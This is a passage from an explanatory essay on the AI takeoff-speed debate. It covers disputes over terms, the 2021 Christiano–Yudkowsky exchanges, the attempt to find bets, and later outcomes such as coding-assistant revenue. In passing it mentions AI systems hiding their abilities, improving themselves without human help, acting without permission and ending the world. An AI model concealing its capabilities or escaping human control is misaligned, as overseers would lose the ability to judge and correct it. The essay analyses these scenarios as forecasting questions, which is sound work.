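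The most damaging reply was that "fast" describes a steep curve, wherever it begins, and had never meant "early". One participant compared driving from Los Angeles to New York on Monday with flying there on Friday. The flight arrives later, but nobody would call it slower. The length of a trip can matter as well as the arrival time, as it does when you are carrying an ice cream cake to a party. Another participant answered that if a friend asks how soon you can be in New York, and you say that the "slowest" flight lands at two and the "fastest" at five, your friend will be confused. Discussions of AI often begin with how soon it will come, so people naturally take "fast" to mean "soon". The first participant came to think that the terms were bad, but still worried that people were confused about the ideas themselves, which new terms would not fix.

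Read this way, Christiano's claim no longer looks paradoxical. The gradual world in the table is like the driver who leaves on Monday and arrives at the same moment as Friday's flight. The driver is slower but has covered more ground at every point along the way. In a later review of Raemon's post, another reader also took "fast" to be about slope, and suggested calling a takeoff "rapid" or "gradual" and its onset "soon" or "late".

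Other commenters doubted that "smooth" and "sharp" described the right quantity. One cared most about the time between the first AI useful enough to transform the world and the first that is superhuman in every domain. If training the first takes 3 × 10³³ arithmetic operations and training the second takes 10³⁴, a little over three times as many, companies might need decades to afford the first and only one more year to afford the second. Progress would be smooth, timelines would be long, and the takeoff would be short. This commenter thought a smooth and short takeoff before 2029 was fairly likely, and noted that anyone who had made the same prediction in 2000 would have been predicting long timelines.

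Raemon objected to "short" and "long" because "short takeoff" sounds too much like "short timelines". Raemon came to suspect that the real problem was the similarity between the two nouns, which both have two syllables and begin with T. Another commenter rejected every pair on the list, because "slow" can mean more than ten years to one person and more than six months to another. It would be better to name a starting point and an end point and say how long it will take to get from one to the other. Davidson had already done this in the model that Alexander reviewed, estimating about three years from AI that can do 20% of jobs, weighted by their economic value, to AI that can do all of them.

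Usage had changed only a little by 2026. That year Thomas Larsen, who works on AI forecasting, still counted "fast" and "slow" takeoff among the widely used concepts in AI safety, but wished people would put less weight on them. His criticism went further than Raemon's because he objected to the concept as well as the name. He considered the doubling criterion arbitrary and saw no reason to think separately about the worlds that meet it. He also thought people attach unstated assumptions to the word, for instance that in a slow takeoff the public will have recognized the danger, or that alignment will be much easier. He preferred to ask when AI will automate coding, then all AI research, then nearly the whole economy, and how far apart those dates will be.

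Larsen's approach removes the ambiguity in the claim that slow takeoff means more change, sooner. It gives each world one date, when output first doubles, and one interval, the time output then takes to go from 2 times to 16 times its starting level. In the gradual world of the table, output first doubles at year 8 and the interval is seven years. In the abrupt world, output first doubles shortly after year 15, or shortly after year 5 if the explosion comes early, and the interval is about seven months either way.

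One reply to Larsen agreed that "fast" and "slow" are bad names but defended the distinction between continuous and discontinuous progress, which had been one of the main points of disagreement in AI safety for about ten years. It argued that a list of dates turns a debate about how AI works into shallow forecasting. This objection has some merit, because two people may give the same interval for different reasons, and someone who expects seven years and someone who expects seven months probably disagree about how much a slightly worse AI can do.

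## Christiano and Yudkowsky in 2021: the same words with different meanings

The complaint about "sooner" took up a few lines of a ten-day argument. On September 14, 2021, Yudkowsky went through Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* section by section in an online chat, objecting as he read, and that evening the two men talked until after midnight. They tried again on September 20 and 21 with Ajeya Cotra, who also forecasts AI progress and who often restated each man's view for the other.

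On the first night, Yudkowsky told Christiano, "You think in a different language than I do." He called Christiano's forecast a "Prophecy" and complained that its opening events could happen in many ways without the later ones following. They spent much of the exchange trying to specify those opening events.

### Growth that never reaches 3,000%

Christiano's essay described the fast-takeoff view as a jump in economic growth from 3% a year to 3,000%. Yudkowsky replied that he instead expected growth of about 5% a year until "everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds", after which there would be no human economy.

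Scott Alexander's account of the debate, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, suggests reconciling the two descriptions by putting a dollar value on whatever the AIs build for their own purposes once people are gone. By that measure, both men were describing an economy that goes straight from ordinary to explosive growth, so this part of their disagreement was about what counts as economic output. The choice still affects how a reader pictures the future, because growth of 3,000% suggests people getting rich very quickly, even though Yudkowsky expected that no people would be left.

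Yudkowsky treated the doubling criterion in the same way. He was happy to argue that no four-year doubling of output would come before the first one-year doubling, provided that an AI consuming and transforming the solar system within days counted as that one-year doubling. With that proviso, the criterion no longer treats sudden extinction as weak economic growth. The remaining disagreement is about what will happen, and it is smaller than the labels suggest, since Christiano told Alexander that he gave fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

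Yudkowsky mainly objected that a lot has to happen for the four-year doubling to come first. Somebody must build an AI general enough to double the world economy, but not so general that adding computing power turns it into something that can end the world. Businesses and governments must adopt it almost at once. Then four years must pass without anyone building anything much more general. He asked what kind of AI this would be, and the best example he could think of was a language model that persuades voters in a few rich countries to accept open borders and more house-building, which doubles output in four years. He was willing to grant this scenario because he thought everyone would still die afterwards.

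A reader of the transcript objected that the essay was about how fast AI would progress, not about whether people would survive it. Yudkowsky thought the two were connected, because he traced much of the danger to the likelihood that AI "hits harder, faster, gets too strong to be adjusted". Christiano thought the danger came from creating competitors with different goals, which could happen at any speed, though a fast takeoff would make preparing in advance more useful.

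Even "the end" had two meanings. Yudkowsky used "the End Times" for the last stretch before AI kills everyone. Christiano remarked that most people would use the phrase for a world whose output doubles in four years. When Yudkowsky asked which impressive feats could not happen before that doubling, Christiano ruled out only feats that would themselves have caused it. Yudkowsky later called this answer "overly valid", because it follows from the definition and gives observers nothing to look for. Yudkowsky placed factories that build factories well after the end, while Christiano expected them before the end but not before the four-year doubling.

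### Twice as fast at what?

Christiano wanted to discuss the moment when AI makes people and AI together twice as good at making further AI progress. He thought anyone who accepted continuous improvement could agree that this moment would come, and could then reason about what happened before and after it.

Yudkowsky tested the definition with a hypothetical case in which a narrow, old-fashioned algorithm helps lay out a chip, and a researcher uses that chip to write a paper in one month instead of two. Christiano said this was not enough, because the whole field had to move twice as fast. Yudkowsky asked whether that included the journal editors who approve the papers. Christiano said no, he meant the field's total output, counting the slow steps only as far as they actually held it back. Yudkowsky pointed out that if a human gatekeeper became the slowest step, the field might never meet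 the condition. Christiano accepted this and said that in that case he would have been wrong.

If human gatekeepers take up a tenth of research time, and AI does everything else ten times as fast, the field moves about five times as fast. If gatekeepers take up more than half the time, the field can't double its speed even if AI does the rest instantly. Two people could therefore agree about everything an AI can do and still disagree about whether it makes research twice as fast.

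Christiano cared about this moment because he expected AI to overtake human researchers when it could improve AI about as fast as they could. He asked why it would overtake them only once it could double its abilities in ten seconds, rather than when doubling took a year. In the follow-up he gave figures for a simplified case in which people and AI improve AI separately. Human researchers double AI's abilities once a year, while AI's own contribution starts tiny and grows. When AI overtakes the old human pace, the next doubling takes about six months and the one after that about three. So even the gradual side of this argument expected the last part to go very quickly.

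Yudkowsky wasn't sure he could translate "roughly as fast as the humans" into any short sentence in his own vocabulary. He pictured a future "full of weird prototypes" that people would look after until the world ended. The comparison of speeds also made no sense to him as history, and he asked when, exactly, our ancestors' intelligence had been as fast as evolution.

Christiano allowed one exception to his rule. He thought a hard takeoff was very likely if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, or were unable to, for reasons unrelated to the AI's abilities, and then one day became willing. They would then start using all of its unused ability at once.

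### No agreed vertical axis

Talking about the speed of research assumes that AI progress has a rate. Christiano asked whether they could at least compare the AI systems of 2021 with those of 2022. "I mean... obviously not?" Yudkowsky replied, and asked what the vertical axis of a graph of AI progress would be. He had a rough feeling that something had moved faster in 2015–2017 than in 2018–2020, but couldn't say what.

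Christiano suggested several measures, predicting that Yudkowsky wouldn't like them. One could track how fast the computing power needed for almost any task falls as methods improve. One could also hold spending fixed and track the quality of the results, or the revenue they bring in. For Go there was Elo, a rating of playing strength that rises with wins and falls with losses. Yudkowsky thought computing power per task would be "a cool thing to measure", but not obviously relevant to anything important. They agreed that Elo becomes unreliable far above human level, where a program's only real opponents are a few other programs. Christiano wondered whether the hard part was combining many tasks into one measure that a person cares about.

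Their argument about Go shows how much depends on the measure of progress used. Yudkowsky saw a break in the trend in AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat Lee Sedol, one of the best human players, in 2016. In the follow-up, Christiano measured the jump in stones, the unit of a Go handicap. Programs had improved by about one stone a year between 1980 and 2015, and he put AlphaGo's later, stronger successor 7 to 10 stones ahead of that trend. About three of those stones came from extra computing power. Without them, the successor was about five or six years ahead of the trend.

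Yudkowsky worried that somebody had chosen stones in hindsight to make history look predictable, and said the obvious measure was Elo. Christiano replied that his stones were just blocks of Elo points, but he redid the calculation. The successor rated about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, and programs had been gaining about 200 points a year. That amounted to 16 years of progress in about five, which put it 11 years ahead of the trend. After allowing for better hardware and for ratings that exaggerate large differences, he settled on about ten years. Nobody had disputed any game results, but his estimate had nearly doubled. It was now close to the size above which AI Impacts had found jumps to be rare.

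Readers of the first transcript had a similar argument about language models. Matthew Barnett pointed out that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, was only a year or two ahead of the trend on a standard test of how well a model predicts text. The pseudonymous writer Gwern answered that nobody had known in advance which abilities would come with which scores. Yudkowsky then asked what it meant to be a gradualist about the important abilities if they had no known relation to the smooth trend lines. Christiano said he was happy to predict the jobs AI does, the money people pay for it or its scores on any existing test. He said Yudkowsky should propose another measure if none of those was right.

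Alexander illustrates Yudkowsky's point with an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. When it goes from 5 to 15, somebody publishes a paper in a minor journal, but when it goes from 66 to 200, all of society changes. Anyone who later finds the right scale will see the same steady growth in both years.

Each had a good point against the other. A smooth trend line helps forecasters only if they know which point on it matters, and in 2021 nobody knew what score an AI would need before it could do its own research. But someone who rejects every proposed measure of progress has trouble claiming that progress jumped, because a jump has to be in some quantity.

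"Big change" caused similar trouble. Yudkowsky thought that a model would need a big architectural innovation to get past GPT-3's limits, not just a bigger version of the same network. One change he counted as big was Transformer-XL, a design that carries information over from one stretch of text to the next, even though its effect had been small. Christiano observed that by this standard big changes were already happening more than once a year. Since both of them expected more, they had to be disagreeing about how much each change would improve performance.

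A few days later they put a number on "big". Christiano said he would be very surprised if, within a few years, a clever idea helped more than spending four times as much on computing power. He granted that the transformer, the design behind GPT-3, had far exceeded that in machine translation. By his reading of the original paper, it was worth about 100 times as much computing power for English to German and about 10 times as much for English to French. Christiano did not expect more gains of that size from a small amount of work and Yudkowsky did, so this disagreement no longer depended on what either of them meant by "big".

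### Nervous people or trillions of dollars

Christiano predicted in his essay that extremely powerful AI would arrive in a world where "crazy stuff" was already happening and everyone was probably freaking out. Yudkowsky asked what Christiano would say if things felt crazy in the AI field and the world ended less than four years later. By "crazy" he meant many people looking around nervously and privately wondering whether he had been right.

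Christiano meant something much more expensive. He imagined Google spending hundreds of billions of dollars on automating AI research, chipmakers expanding so fast that they bid up the prices of their supplies, and companies funding much of this through soaring share prices. He estimated that the world was then spending about $100 billion a year on hardware research and $10 billion on AI research, and he expected something more like trillions.

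Yudkowsky pointed out that Tesla and Bitcoin had also soared in value without much effect on housing or steel production. Christiano thought steel output would probably stay flat too, because all the new capacity would go into computers. A steelworker could therefore see little change at work even in the scenario Christiano called crazy. Yudkowsky said that investment and revenue in the trillions sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. A week later he said, more mildly, that even very large sums would not refute him, but that spending more than about $50 billion on a single project would start to favor Christiano's view.

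"Freaking out" was also ambiguous. It could mean only that people would be alarmed, or that governments would do what a worried AI researcher would do in their place. The first claim was easy to grant, but Yudkowsky thought the second was wishful. His example was Covid. People were alarmed, but rich countries did not rush to build more vaccine factories once they had most of their own vaccines, and the American drug regulator kept to its leisurely pace.

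### Why output mattered to Christiano and not to Yudkowsky

Christiano repeatedly used revenue and output as measures because he knew of no other general way to tell whether something was a big deal that people cared about. These measures also gave him a reason to set aside cases like Go. One person had written most of Zen, a leading Go program before AlphaGo, so a large team could improve on it easily. When an improvement is worth a lot of money, many people compete to make it, and they use up the easy gains.

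Yudkowsky wrote that caring about GDP "still feels pretty alien to me". He thought that by 2021 small amounts of cleverness no longer had much effect on the economy. Scientists could design a vaccine in a day, but a company then needed years to get permission to sell it. He blamed regulation for most of the cost of airplanes and medical technology, and thought that better ways to build houses were of little use where building was illegal. Only inventions clever enough to get around the rules could succeed on a large scale. An improved version of e-gold, an early digital currency, would have been illegal, but Bitcoin evaded regulators long enough to become worth a trillion dollars.

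For the same reason, he considered a car that could drive itself in 99% of situations almost worthless. People could gain a lot by building new, fenced cities where only such cars drove, but he didn't believe that anyone on Earth would be able to. In a world similar to ours but with open borders and no laws restricting the supply of housing and medicine, he found it very plausible that output would double before AGI had a major impact, though maybe not within four years. In the real world, he expected output to stay on trend until some AI was powerful enough to act without permission.

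He also had a reason that didn't depend on regulation. World output is the sum of an enormous number of things, many of which depend on several earlier steps, so improving one step barely changes the total. This makes output one of the smoothest measures and a poor way to detect the effects of early AI.

Christiano and Cotra thought Yudkowsky was looking at the wrong industries, since anyone would forecast slow growth in housing and health care. They expected the early growth in factories, solar panels, robots, chips, mining equipment and power lines, and in software and logistics that customers never see. Google already used machine learning to divide work among its chips, and no regulator had stopped it. Some countries might refuse to build such things, but Christiano thought it unlikely that the whole world would.

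Yudkowsky partly conceded the point. He imagined world output rising by only 10%, but with the whole increase coming from computing power, whose production had quadrupled from 2.5% of the total. (Quadrupling would actually add 7.5%.) He said this started to feel like part of a foom story. Growth in general did not, because he guessed that doubling the amount of hardware would bring AGI forward by only about three months. Christiano guessed about a year.

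Christiano also conceded that whether all this physical production exploded was less central than how AI would speed up its own software research and how much money people would be spending when that began. He described a fast takeoff that he considered coherent, though unlikely, in which the earlier systems have no effect on the physical economy and AI improves its own software before anything large happens in the outside world.

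These concessions considerably narrow the dispute over output. A law that keeps driverless cars off the road does not stop a laboratory from using its own models to write its code. Yudkowsky's argument about regulation is therefore a reason to expect world output to stay on trend, but he needed a separate argument that AI would contribute little to AI research until the very end.

### What Christiano learned about Yudkowsky's forecast

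Christiano had been arguing that if the world could end out of nowhere, then products earning $100 billion a year should also sometimes appear out of nowhere. Near the end of the first night, he said his "main update" from the conversation was that Yudkowsky did not predict this. As Christiano now understood Yudkowsky's view, a company might surprise everyone with a model that could end the world, but regulation, local opposition to building and general sluggishness would keep any company from surprising everyone with a model that earned a fortune.

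Yudkowsky accepted this but added that the AI that ends the world would be the first of its kind. It might be the first to reach what he called "the real core of generality", or the first whose improvements more than sustained themselves. Christiano said this seemed to be the real disagreement and that he found such models "bonkers". He also noticed that this disagreement led to few differences in what they expected to see beforehand.

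The update changed what could count as evidence. Christiano had been treating steady growth in AI revenue as a series of small surprises for Yudkowsky, but such growth fits both views if regulation blocks sudden fortunes. Christiano also concluded that if the two views led to the same predictions until the end, Yudkowsky could not claim that events such as AlphaGo had already proved him right. Yudkowsky liked this conclusion less. Alexander, who found the direct conversation "kind of disappointing", remarks that the two worlds look the same until you are dead. The similarity made it hard to find anything to bet on.

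Alexander also separates Yudkowsky's contingent objections to the doubling criterion from his fundamental ones. The contingent objections include regulation and the possibility that an AI hides its abilities. Even with permissive laws and AIs that didn't hide their abilities, Christiano and Yudkowsky would have disagreed about where the crucial system would come from and what its predecessors could do.

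### A prototype at the edge of the field

Christiano and Yudkowsky had to settle what "AGI tech" was before they could argue about where the crucial system would come from. Yudkowsky meant whatever would end the world if people scaled it up far enough. Christiano didn't think that could be a separate technology. He said "it's all the same stuff", so a technique that helped with general problem solving would also help with everything else people do with machine learning.

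Yudkowsky then asked whether Christiano's forecast required the AI that ends the world to be an obvious example of a technology already earning trillions, rather than a strange relative of it on which somebody could spend a billion dollars before anyone else had spent a hundred million. Christiano agreed with this as a prediction and thought they could make it more precise.

Yudkowsky argued against it from the history of invention. He said new technologies very often begin as unprecedented prototypes within big fields, because the most popular approaches were not the best investments. The Wright brothers' airplane received a tiny share of the world's spending on transportation. When DeepMind built AlphaGo, other companies were investing billions in better software, but no other team with about fifteen people and a large company's chips was building a system quite like it.

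Yudkowsky also borrowed an idea from the investor Peter Thiel, who uses "secrets" for things that people could find out but few yet know. Yudkowsky read Christiano's forecast as leaving no secrets on the way to AGI, with many powerful actors already knowing which path was profitable and investing in it. He had written fiction about a world that works this well, where vaccine factories are ready before a pandemic begins, and he pointed out that Earth was not like that.

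Yudkowsky accepted that the path to AGI might not be secret. AGI might come from extending work that had already made people rich, or even from exactly the work that everyone was rushing to invest in, though that sounded "a little less like the tech history I know". He objected to assuming by default that the path would be crowded. Even on a crowded path, one company could be well ahead while its rivals invested billions, as the chipmaker TSMC was in 2021 and Intel had been before it.

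Christiano answered that big jumps happen where few people have been trying, as when Go programs improved sharply after a large laboratory took over from individual programmers. Yudkowsky suggested that the crucial prototype might be like a program that doesn't work until its makers learn one trick, such as batch normalization, which keeps the numbers inside a network within a workable range. Christiano said this happens to individual projects all the time, but not to the best ones, which have already found the easy improvements.

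Even the atomic bomb, which he considered the outer limit of what was plausible, had taken years and tens of billions of dollars, and the country that built it accounted for about 35% of the world's spending on munitions. He thought Yudkowsky had to be assuming that few people would work on a technology that could give its owner a decisive advantage.

In a later session that Yudkowsky held with several other researchers, Cotra stated Christiano's side most clearly. She granted that inventions happen for the first time, but said that they start as poor prototypes and have a big impact only after a lot more investment. Christiano thought that AlexNet, a 2012 neural network for recognizing images, was AI's equivalent of the Wright brothers' first flight at Kitty Hawk, and that AI was now in the equivalent of the decades when aircraft grew into an industry. The height to which people could fly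 jumped at Kitty Hawk because almost nobody had been working on it, but the cost of traveling a mile did not jump, because many people were already trying to lower it. Yudkowsky thought that the Kitty Hawk of AGI was still to come, so he and Christiano could agree about the history of aviation and still disagree about which stage of it AI had reached.

Carl Shulman, who had also taken part in the Hanson debate, thought the history of technology was strong evidence against a sudden leap. People had already explored a vast space of ideas, including in computer science, and a single idea had very rarely caused an enormous jump without cruder versions coming first. He expected AI progress to accelerate wildly anyway once AI was improving its own hardware and software, and thought it would take a "separate, additional miracle" for a secret algorithm to cause a leap at exactly that moment.

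Rob Bensinger, another participant, objected that whether an algorithm can do human-level scientific reasoning with little compute is a fact about the physical world. He did not see how anyone could learn it from the sizes of ships and bridges, which AI Impacts had studied. Yudkowsky strongly agreed. To him, the arrival of AGI was "just a Thing That Happens" and not the climax of a trend. Cotra replied that the records showed how often somebody finds a trick that greatly improves a technology that people already spend heavily on, and that this comparison did not depend on minds being like bridges.

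The records favor Christiano on how thoroughly a crowded field searches, but they are much weaker evidence of how large a gain remains to be found. The AI systems of the day were better evidence of that, but the two men interpreted them differently. Christiano did not think GPT-3 lacked a core of generality, and he expected its successors to improve smoothly to human level. If he was right, the crude prototype already existed and was in the middle of the field. Yudkowsky thought something essential was missing, in which case it could have turned up almost anywhere.

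One reader of the first transcript thought Yudkowsky had made the choice too stark. A slow takeoff rules out one enormous secret, but different companies could still discover many medium-sized ones, each worth perhaps a billion dollars. The reader said the real question was how lumpy progress would be. Christiano's factor of four, given two months before this comment, was one answer.

### The same thing, only slower

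Yudkowsky also suggested that much of Christiano's forecast was about ruling out a world-ending prototype unless an earlier version had contained 90% of the technology and earned a trillion dollars. Christiano replied that he had no strong view about whether an earlier version would contain that much of the technology, and that his claim was about what earlier systems could do. He expected that years before anyone had a system that could foom in a day, someone would have one that could foom in a month, and that the slower system would foom first.

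This matters for judging Yudkowsky's commentary, because in much of it he argues that 95% of the ingredients need not produce even 10% of the result. For example, an AI with 19 of the 20 insights it needs may be nowhere near 95% as capable. Christiano could accept that without giving up his claim, but another of Yudkowsky's examples does bear on it. Yudkowsky pointed out that a year before Bitcoin, no cryptocurrency had carried even a tenth of Bitcoin's transactions, although most of the ideas were available. Christiano's best reply is the one he gave about Go, that little investment was at stake. He considered Bitcoin small even compared with the AI industry of 2021.

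In the follow-up, Christiano and colleagues restated the claim in terms of how long a given AI would take to foom without human help. Christiano thought people could already build an AI that would do so in a finite time, but that nobody was trying because it would be uselessly slow. He guessed that the time might halve every year. Going from two years to two hours takes about 13 halvings, so at that pace the two-year system would appear about 13 years before the two-hour system and finish fooming about 11 years before anyone could build the faster one.

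Yudkowsky agreed that an AI able to foom in two years would come before one able to do it in two hours, but he doubted that the gap between them would be more than two years. Cotra then suggested that he and Christiano disagreed about how the time an AI needs to foom would fall as systems improved. That time is infinite for weak systems, because they can never foom. She thought Yudkowsky expected it to drop from infinity to a fairly small number, whereas Christiano expected it to drop to a large number and shrink from there. Christiano said that this was probably the main disagreement.

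Christiano and Yudkowsky did not disagree much about how long takeoff would last. Cotra recalled that Yudkowsky had allowed for anything from two hours to a couple of years between subhuman and superhuman AI, depending on how it came about. Christiano expected about a couple of years. Measured by duration, as Bostrom proposed, the two forecasts could therefore have been the same.

Christiano had written that mediocre self-improvers would come before great ones. Yudkowsky agreed, but said that Christiano needed "before" to mean five years before, and that his argument did not rule out five days. The best argument for a short gap is that feedback loops have thresholds, as in the nuclear pile that Yudkowsky often cited. Like the loops he described in 2008, they either die out or run away, so a slight change in design could turn an AI that never takes off into one that takes off quickly.

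The best argument for a large number is that AI can speed up research long before it can do all the work. Alexander imagined a laboratory in which each breakthrough takes some human labor and some AI labor. As the AI improves, the human labor falls to perhaps a thousandth of an hour shortly before it reaches zero, so removing the people completely makes little difference. He thought Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, had probably made AI research a little easier already. A sudden takeoff from there would require a long period in which better AI brings almost no further help, followed by superintelligence, and Alexander saw no evidence for such a period. He also pointed out that interns do much of the work in some laboratories, even though only the professor can solve certain problems.

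Alexander's argument makes a sudden start seem less likely, because it shows how help with research could build up in small steps. It doesn't show how long the steps would take, or whether laboratories would use each system as soon as it was good enough. Yudkowsky saw "nothing very surprising" about a powerful prototype whose predecessors had never automated much research, either because they were no good at it or because big companies had not adopted them. Christiano expected coding assistants to go from bad to slightly less bad and so on, and to speed up programmers' work very significantly long before the end.

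## The search for a bet, and how the predictions came out

Christiano and Yudkowsky also tried to turn their argument into bets. A bet is a stricter version of Chalmers's test, because two people can bet only if they agree on how to describe a future event and then give it different odds. If they can't find such an event, they may have been arguing about words, or they may disagree about something that will happen too late for the winner to collect.

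On the first night, Christiano said he would be happy to record predictions about 2025. In the comments on his discussion with Yudkowsky, he offered to bet on any topic Yudkowsky chose in AI, science or technology. After more than two months of discussion, they had agreed on one bet, about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for teenagers.

### Two forecasts that agree until the end

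Yudkowsky thought the basic problem in finding a bet was that the hard and soft takeoff stories start the same way. People who hold either view will forecast the next few years by extending current trends in a straight line, where such trends exist.

Yudkowsky asked what Christiano would accept as evidence for Yudkowsky's view before any catastrophe. Christiano suggested that machine learning might hit obstacles on the way to human level, or that performance might jump in some area people cared about, though he doubted that Yudkowsky expected many such jumps. The claim about a simple core of generality was no use for betting, because it would be confirmed at about the same time as the catastrophe. Yudkowsky said there would be "some tiny utility" in hearing six months beforehand that he was right.

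Christiano and Yudkowsky also paid attention to different things. Yudkowsky cared much less about how much money went into a company like Intel, so he had never tried to become an expert on it. In another conversation with Christiano in November 2021, Yudkowsky complained that whenever he named an event, he was told that the present world was too unlike the one Christiano's forecast was about. He admitted to having a similar problem, since he thought the future was mostly unpredictable.

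That conversation began with a result Yudkowsky thought might refute Christiano outright. A program called EfficientZero had learned to play Atari games from 100,000 frames, about two hours of play. Gwern estimated that its predecessor, DeepMind's MuZero, would have needed about four times as much data. Christiano accepted that figure for the sake of argument and guessed that the two previous years had brought gains of about fourfold and twofold. He said that MuZero had not held the record on this task, and that the small academic group that held it had faced little competition. He gave jumps like this a probability of perhaps 10%, and said that nobody could show much by citing them one at a time without also counting the years that had none.

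Yudkowsky then asked what would count as evidence against Christiano's view. Christiano's answer was a big, valuable application that came from a clever insight in a field where few people were working. He would have been truly surprised if the Atari paper had turned out to be crucial to making robots work. His view therefore ruled out some outcomes, but mainly in well-funded fields, and in 2021 he considered even language modeling thousands of times smaller than the semiconductor industry.

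### Growth, translation and chatbots

The most direct candidate for a bet was world economic growth. Christiano proposed betting that world output would grow by 10% in some year before catastrophe, which meant that Yudkowsky could not win until the catastrophe happened. Yudkowsky wanted to exclude a rebound from a pandemic, but agreed that 10% growth clearly caused by AI would look like the start of Christiano's forecast coming true.

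Christiano tried to fix this in early 2022, in the comments on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave a 25% chance that automation would cause four consecutive years of output growth above 10% before 2045. Yudkowsky would win once it became clear that there was no time left for four such years, for example if output grew by 50% in one year after growing by less than 10% the year before. Christiano admitted that paying out just before the end was unsatisfying. He could also have won without the four-year doubling that his own criterion requires, because four years of 10% growth raise output by only 46%.

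Yudkowsky had meanwhile listed things he thought were more likely in Christiano's world than in his own. The list included $10 trillion spent on training a single AI model, and ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year. Christiano didn't expect many such programmers, and he thought $10 trillion training runs would come only after humanity had faced the dangers of AI. He suggested betting on $1 billion training runs instead.

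Machine translation looked more promising because it was a near-term question. Yudkowsky asked whether, in 2024, he would be able to hire an artist who spoke no English and talk with them almost seamlessly. Christiano's median forecast was real-time translation about as good as a fairly skilled bilingual person typing as fast as possible. He expected Google to be well ahead and to give most of it away, with the whole business bringing in tens of millions of dollars a year. Yudkowsky expected much the same economics. Their forecasts differed mainly in spread, with Christiano more confident that Google would win and that the method would be boring. It takes many such forecasts to tell a narrow distribution from a wide one with the same center.

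Yudkowsky committed himself a little on romantic chatbots, which he thought would earn $1 billion a year before cars could drive themselves freely on ordinary roads. He added that the chatbots might already be earning that much in China. He also wrote that he "wouldn't be especially surprised" if chatbots or translation suddenly spread into new areas. Christiano replied that the two of them needed much more precise predictions to find a disagreement.

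He claimed that nearly all AI profits in the near future would come from areas that had recently been almost as profitable. He would not be very surprised if a company that spent $1 billion a year on some technology went from no profit to $1 billion a year, but he would be surprised if one that spent $1 billion in total then took in $100 billion a year. These figures were more useful than the word "jump," but they left an enormous range of outcomes that need not surprise either man.

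### Ten million dollars, doubling every year

Christiano gave his most specific commercial forecast on the first night. He expected the value of Codex, OpenAI's new programming assistant, to climb quickly to something under $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years, or if it leapt ahead within two and programmers adopted it everywhere. He half offered to bet on "literally anything else but that". Christiano wanted an over-under bet, in which one side bets above a chosen figure and the other below it, because he thought their forecasts should differ on large jumps in value.

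Yudkowsky and Christiano never agreed on terms for a bet. Yudkowsky worried that competition could keep a tool's revenue low even if it was very useful, and Christiano worried that programmers might be slow to adopt a tool that had improved suddenly.

If revenue had reached $10 million in 2022 and then followed Christiano's curve, it would have been $80 million in 2025 and $160 million in 2026. Anthropic announced in December 2025 that its coding assistant, Claude Code, was earning at a rate of $1 billion a year, six months after its general release. In February 2026 the company put the rate above $2.5 billion, so this one product was already earning about sixteen times the forecast for 2026. To get from $10 million in 2022 to $1 billion in 2025, revenue would have to multiply by about 4.6 every year.

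Christiano would have lost an over-under bet on these numbers, but it is less clear that he would have lost a bet on smoothness. Claude Code went from nothing to $1 billion very quickly, but it entered a market that others had built up. Microsoft had said in 2024 that Copilot, the assistant first built on Codex, was a bigger business than all of GitHub had been when Microsoft bought it in 2018. Anthropic had also spent billions of dollars on its models, so Claude Code was not a violation by Christiano's own standard for surprising profits.

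Coding assistants earned far more than Christiano predicted, but this error slightly supports his broader view of takeoff. He forecast that AI would earn enormous sums well before it became overwhelming, while Yudkowsky found revenue in the trillions hard to imagine.

### Who may claim credit

The search for bets became heated because Yudkowsky often said that events had already vindicated him. In his commentary on Christiano's essay, he wrote that people who accepted such arguments get "caught flatfooted" by developments like AlphaGo and GPT-3. Christiano found this condescending. He said that AlphaGo had not surprised him much and that GPT-3 was much closer to his expectations than to Yudkowsky's. He thought that anyone who wanted to claim vindication afterwards had to say something beforehand about what they expected.

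Yudkowsky replied that it wasn't enough for Christiano to report in hindsight that GPT-3 had not surprised him. He thought Dario Amodei, who had worked on the GPT models at OpenAI, deserved some credit for having predicted the result. If Christiano thought the future was more predictable than Yudkowsky did, Yudkowsky argued, he could write down what he expected over the next five years and get credit for it, whether or not anybody disagreed.

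Christiano asked what he was supposed to do in that game if his view was simply that crazy things seldom happen. He preferred to compare probabilities. For example, Yudkowsky might give each of five crazy events a 20% chance, and Christiano might give each 5%. If none of them happened, the evidence would favor Christiano by a factor of about 2.4, and if exactly one happened, it would favor Yudkowsky by a factor of about 2. If Yudkowsky had given no probability, an observer who saw one of the five events happen could say that Christiano had been somewhat overconfident, but not that Yudkowsky had done better.

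Their exchange about the chipmaker Nvidia shows how the rule works. Christiano predicted that Nvidia's shares would do worse than those of other companies exposed to AI, because it could not keep selling chips at what he thought was a tenfold markup. He had already lost a similar bet over the previous year, when his semiconductor shares rose 50% and Nvidia rose 70%. Yudkowsky had no counterprediction. Christiano invited him to make one, "but no saying in retrospect that reality proved you right if you don't". Nvidia went on to become the most valuable company in the world. Christiano was badly wrong, but Yudkowsky gets no credit because he hadn't made a prediction.

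Christiano's rule seems right for his own dispute with Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky's claim to have done better than Hanson is different, because the two had put opposing views in writing in 2008. But we can infer little about Christiano from a win over Hanson, because Christiano had not made Hanson's predictions. Christiano later regretted trying to claim "the epistemic high ground".

### Gold medals and hardest problems

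The only bet came out of the same comment thread. Christiano had mentioned theorem proving as an area worth watching, and Yudkowsky thought he might be more optimistic about it than Christiano was. Yudkowsky said he would not be at all surprised by a run of shocking headlines in 2023, followed in 2024 by an AI that met the IMO grand challenge. The challenge was to build an AI that wins a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). High-school students at the IMO try to solve three problems a day for two days, with four and a half hours each day and seven points per problem.

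Christiano first put the probability of success in 2024 at about 1%. He soon raised this to 2%, and gave just under 4% for success by the end of 2025. Another commenter pointed out that the estimate for 2025 on Metaculus, a forecasting website, was about 8%. Yudkowsky responded with an estimate of at least 16%.

Christiano then looked at old competition papers and found that completely solving four of the six problems was enough for gold more often than he had remembered. Some years also had several problems that suited machines. He doubled his probability of an AI winning gold to 8% and kept 4% for an AI solving the hardest problem.

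Christiano set the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* in February 2022. The main prediction was whether an AI "made before the IMO is able to get a gold", under the time limits of the grand challenge, in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano put the probability below 8% and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. The second prediction concerned the hardest problem, which would be number 6 unless number 6 was geometry, or number 6 was algebra and number 3 was combinatorics, in which case it would be number 3. Yudkowsky did not give odds for this prediction.

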